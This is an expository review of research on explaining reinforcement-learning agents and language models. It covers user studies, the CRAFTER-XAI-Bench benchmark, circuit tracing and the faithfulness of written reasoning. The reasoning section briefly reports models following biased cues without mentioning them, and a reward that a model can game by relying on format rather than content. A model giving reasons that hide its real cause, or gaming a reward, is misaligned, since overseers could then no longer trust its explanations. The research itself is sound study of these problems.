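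They conclude that an explanation may not need perfect fidelity to be useful, but by fidelity they mean how much an image looks like the real game. In a separate study, 30 people rated the generated frames 4.00 out of 6 for realism on average, compared with 4.97 for real frames. The generated frames were still accurate about the point that mattered, because the ship stayed in place in every frame generated for the faulty agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) also shows examples in which two ways of generating frames leave the ship in place for the faulty agent but sometimes change it for the normal one. The experiment therefore shows that an unrealistic picture can be useful, but it doesn't show that a false claim about the agent can be useful.

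### Two true explanations, one easier to use

Equally faithful explanations can also differ in how easy they are to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict an agent's next action in a 20-by-20 maze, using decision trees that matched the agent in at least 99% of sampled states. A complete tree gave an action at every leaf, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the agent differed from "Alice," whose simple rule the participants had memorized. The contrastive tree's other leaves read "same as Alice."

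Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 people who took part, 36 failed the practice questions and were left out, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with such trees. The table shows how often the others predicted the agent's action correctly:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive | Significant advantage |
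|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Complete tree felt easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete tree was faster and felt easier |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete tree was faster |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |

Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly, but the complete trees did better on speed or perceived difficulty whenever they were no larger than the contrastive trees. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort.

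This is a reason not to assume that people will find contrastive explanations easier because they use them in conversation. But these trees only show where two policies differ, and don't compare the consequences of their actions. The largest had ten leaves, while the exact tree for the 100-by-100 grid has 199. Narayanan and colleagues think that contrastive trees might do better when the complete tree is too large to understand, which is the case that matters for large problems.

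### Preferring an explanation and understanding the agent

Many studies only ask people what they think of an explanation. In the 82-person pilot by van der Waa and colleagues, participants saw pairs of example explanations for the grid with the monster and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to favor explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. They didn't have to predict or repair anything, and the pilot didn't test whether the explanations were faithful.

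The preference may also depend on the size of the problem. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next move on their grid was usually obvious, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial. The next move would often be less obvious in a complicated game.

A comparison on Ms. Pacman shows that people's ratings can reveal little. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents with four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a game screen and an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent had. Every screen appeared with all four goals, so people couldn't identify the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

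| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influence the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the video and the description of the next action almost equally for understanding, but they were right nearly twice as often with the video. When they felt very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

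A correct description of the next action is faithful, but it reveals little about the agent's goal, since an agent with any of the four goals might move left. It could still help answer a different question. The expected rewards helped mainly in identifying the goal of losing a life, where accuracy was 50.5%, because that was the only goal with negative rewards.

Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on ratings to judge whether people can act on an explanation. Ratings are still used, for example in *CausalXRL* (2026), where participants reported whether the explanations had helped them understand the agents and whether they could anticipate the agents' next moves. Objective tests are also fairly rare. In a review by Milani and colleagues, cited by Towers and colleagues, only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included any user study.

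These studies, which cover small mazes and Atari games, show that faithful explanations can fail to help on problems of either size. None tests the same method on the same task at several sizes, so they don't show how quickly usefulness declines as a problem grows.

### Is a false explanation good enough if it works?

The false claim that the cooling agent ignores its sensor leads to the same repair as the truth, so the two are equally good if only usefulness matters. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method could raise their score by "short-circuiting understanding rather than building it." They describe repair as one important purpose of an explanation among several, but don't claim it is the most important.

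One reply is that a false explanation is unlikely to keep working. Rachum and colleagues list nine possible faults. If an explanation pointed at random to one of three parts of the code for each one, it would have a 1 in 19,683 chance of being right about all nine.

A method could also help without relying on luck or using any information about the agent. Five of the nine faults involve the reward, so a method that always recommended checking the reward function would often help the repairer. Researchers could detect this by giving the repairer an explanation of a different agent. If the repair score stayed the same, the help didn't come from anything true about the broken agent.

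Usefulness and truth are more closely connected when the task is prediction. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), a language model follows an explanation to predict another model's outputs. If it relies only on the explanation, its predictions can be right only where the explanation matches the other model's behavior. An explanation that works for many varied inputs must therefore be largely right about what the other model does, although it may still be wrong about why. But in the experiment the language model also receives training data, so accurate predictions could come partly from the data.

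The harm from a false but useful explanation depends on what the reader can check. An engineer can run the repaired agent and see whether it still overcools the room. A regulator who wants to know why the agent wasted energy for a month usually can't run that test, and would believe the wrong cause.

The engineer also has reason to want a faithful explanation, because a benchmark can test an explanation on only a few of the tasks people will use it for, just as a sample covers only a few of an agent's states. If an unfaithful explanation leaves her believing that the agent ignores its temperature sensor, she might later remove the sensor to save money, and the agent would lose the reading it uses to control the cooling.

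## Open worlds and language models, where states cannot be listed

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their influence predictors in Crafter, a survival game with far too many states to check one by one. The agent sees a map of 9 by 7 squares, its inventory, its vital signs and the light level. Even with only two kinds of terrain, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible maps, and Crafter has more than two.

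In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim and colleagues used this game to build CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark for explanations that language models write about agents. It tests whether an explanation is true of a particular agent, not just plausible to someone who knows the game.

### Three agents with different goals

Kim and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for progress toward diamonds, Item Hoarder for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. For example, a user might ask why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, or whether it would change its plan if it knew where a diamond was.

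To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction has a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state, and the exact action the agent should take after the edit. For example, if the claim is that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high, the edit could lower its health and the predicted action could be moving left to get away. Software then makes each edit and runs the agent. The score is the share of predictions that match what the agent does.

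A true explanation can still lose points. For example, health may affect what the agent does, but with low health it might go to sleep instead of moving left. Crafter has 17 actions, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against reading a score as the share of true statements in an explanation. The score is better suited to comparing methods.

### Testing the draft against the agent

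Their own method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), checks an explanation before the user sees it:

1. A language model gathers evidence with up to four tools. One estimates Shapley values, and another summarizes five important moments from the episode. A third searches for a similar state in which the agent acts differently, and the last edits the state and reports the agent's new action.
2. The language model drafts an explanation.
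3. It splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each uncertain one. For these tests it can use only the last two tools, because their answers come from running the agent.
4. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges the rest.

For example, a draft explanation might be that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the state and running the agent again. The explanation fails if the agent still makes the pickaxe.

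The table shows the average scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
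| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote fluent explanations that seemed informative, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were right. Asking the model to reflect on its draft didn't help. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts and scored the results together, FAX scored 0.22 higher than general reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

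Part of the gain may come from FAX's tests resembling the benchmark's, since both edit the state and run the agent. If an explanation reports the result of an edit, the evaluator can easily copy that result as its prediction. Kim and colleagues gave less credit for copied edits in a separate experiment on tabular data, but they don't describe doing so for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare FAX with a method that queries the agent equally often without targeting specific claims.

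More than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were still wrong. The tests are also expensive, raising the average number of tokens per question from about 15,000 to 39,000. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

### Why general knowledge can pass an easier test

The experiment on tabular data used three familiar datasets, on diabetes, credit and repeat offending. It tested whether an explanation predicted if an edit would raise or lower a classifier's output, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method, while FAX scored 0.70. A model that has learned that high glucose is a sign of diabetes can predict what a diabetes classifier will do without examining it.

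To test whether the language model without tools was relying on general knowledge, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers. The language model's average score fell, although the paper gives the new average as 0.68 in its text and 0.60 in its table. The fall came mainly from the data on repeat offending, and the score rose on the diabetes data. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model relied on general knowledge.

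A small grid has the same weakness if every agent on it is trying to reach the goal. "It goes Up to get closer to the goal" sounds right for nearly all of them, and someone could write it without knowing anything about the particular agent. In Crafter, the right action in a state can depend on whether the agent's objective is diamonds or a full inventory. Kim and colleagues also show a state in which two of the agents choose the same action for different reasons.

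The problem is that the task is too predictable, rather than too small. Researchers could train several agents with different goals on one small grid and test whether an explanation fits the right agent. This would make the test harder to pass with general knowledge, and they could still check every state.

### A language model's state is its text

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the whole text so far, and each action adds a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. As with Atari states, agreement between an explanation and the model on a sample of prompts supports conclusions only about prompts drawn in the same way.

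A language model is easier to study than a robot in one respect, because researchers can replace a token and let the model continue from there without having to predict how a physical object would move.

### Replacing part of the network

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built surrogates for parts of two Anthropic language models: a small model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

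A language model of this type alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons, which process it. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement for these blocks and left the attention unchanged. The replacement has millions of units, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers can often describe a unit in words, such as "in an acronym."

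Training minimizes the sum

Σ ‖replacement's output − original block's output‖² + λ × penalty for active units

where the first part adds up the error over all layers, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly training favors fewer active units.

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of sampled prompts. Agreement rose with the number of units in the replacement. The sample excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes easy tokens.

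The largest replacements for the two models compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the replacement | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number of active units per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement for the larger model was less accurate even though it had three times as many units. This suggests that faithfulness fell with model size, but reconstruction error doesn't measure how often the final token matches. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because a replacement with more units might have reduced Haiku's error.

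Replacing the blocks lets errors build up from layer to layer, much as a surrogate's mistakes build up over an episode. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the exact error at each layer and keep the original attention fixed. The corrected version always gives the original output because of this correction, so the match isn't evidence that it works in the same way as the original model.

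They tested that separately by changing the activity inside both versions and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

### How much of one answer fits in a diagram

The explanation a person reads is a graph showing which units influence one another on a single prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the method removes the less important ones. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

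| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much the graph accounts for of the influence on its important nodes. Surrogate trees involve a similar trade-off between length and accuracy, but a tree covers a whole policy, while this graph covers only one token of one answer.

The graphs can also miss the main step. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a unit for text following "(b)." It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were unexplained errors. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to how unusual the prompt was, so the method may work worst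 on the strange inputs that safety researchers most want to understand.

The researchers could check every unit on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, because there are only 10,000 of them. They had previously labeled one unit "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 usually followed when it was active in sampled text. The complete check showed that the unit responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but not to 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. Most topics have no complete list of cases to check, so a wrong label that fits the samples can go unnoticed.

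Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organizations have since replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for research on language models' internals. Some later studies still use small models. For example, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and does not claim that its results will immediately generalize to larger models or long reasoning.

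Another approach is to look for a small part of the original network that can reproduce its output without the rest. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that in a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, could reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely tokens. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore be smaller than the network itself, but a small part of a network with billions of parameters can still be too large to read.

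### What a model writes before it acts

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text works partly like a readable policy if it determines the answer, but it may be only a rationalization if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found models can follow a biased cue without mentioning it, or reach the same answer after researchers cut or corrupt the reasoning.

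Mendi and Bent studied a simpler decision, whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. Their data came from about 16,000 artificial conversations, and speaking was right about 13% of the time. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can decide with or without writing its reasoning first. They also fine-tuned a version to decide directly.

| Model | Written reasoning | Spoke when it should have been silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
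|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original | Yes | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned | No | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 62.4% | 23.7% |

The fine-tuned model works best without reasoning. Turning reasoning on to learn why the model speaks changes its policy to a much worse one, so the reasoning would describe that policy instead of the original.

Mendi and Bent tested whether the reasoning affects the original model's decisions by cutting it off halfway, which changed 27.7% of them. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The filler contained no reasons, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. The better evidence that the reasoning matters is the gap of 12.6 percentage points between the two results, which shows that the first half of the real reasoning kept some decisions the same. Mendi and Bent call this influence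 modest.

They also tried to predict the model's decision from its internal activity, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the original model, the score was about 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely better than the 0.63 obtained from the conversation's text alone. It stayed near that level for three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.98 by the end. For the fine-tuned model, it was above 0.99 before the model wrote any text. The original model therefore seems to decide late, although its high score at the end could partly come from what it has just written.

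Reinforcement learning didn't make the decisions depend more on the reasoning. Mendi and Bent used the reward

reward = c × (1 + 0.3d)

where c is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. On the test with filler, three models trained this way had gaps of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 percentage points, all below the original model's 12.6. The reward has the same flaw as the simple test, because a model can earn the bonus by depending on the format of its reasoning and ignoring the content.

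The stated reasons did become more accurate in another sense, matching the dataset's label for why help was needed 47.4% of the time after training with this reward, up from 37.8% in the original model. But these percentages don't show how often the stated reason drove the decision, because a model can name the right reason for speaking without having spoken for that reason. The labels are also unreliable, because two people who sorted 120 of the model's explanations into the same categories agreed on only 38.3% of them.

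Mendi and Bent also tried a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, but only to compare the quality of its decisions. They tested the reasoning itself on one model at one size.

### The same method on two control problems

The findings on written reasoning apply to language-model agents, but not to the Crafter agents, which write nothing. Replacement networks might work on other neural networks, but a 50% match on difficult tokens can't be compared with a 99% match on Atari actions, because there are thousands of possible tokens and far fewer Atari actions, the tests select different states, and the surrogates are of different kinds.

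In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to CartPole and to LunarLander, which has twice as many features and actions. They gave language models a state, the agent's action, and a list of how much each feature had influenced that action. Experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness, meaning whether they described the physics and the agent's goal correctly.

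| Language model | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On the larger problem, the share of explanations with outright errors rose by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o and by more than 40 for both LLaMA models. It didn't rise for DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, which were trained to reason at length. After fine-tuning on 500 examples for each problem, even the smallest LLaMA model scored 2.00 on CartPole and 1.90 on LunarLander. The decline in quality therefore depended on the model writing the explanation as well as on the problem. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may not have trouble with a problem of this size.

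Belouadah and colleagues used only 15 states from each problem, and LunarLander is much smaller than Crafter. They also scored fidelity by checking whether an explanation mentioned the most influential features, which the prompt had already listed. If that list was wrong about the agent, an explanation could repeat the mistake and still get a perfect score. Running the agent on edited states, as CRAFTER-XAI-Bench does, could expose some of these mistakes.
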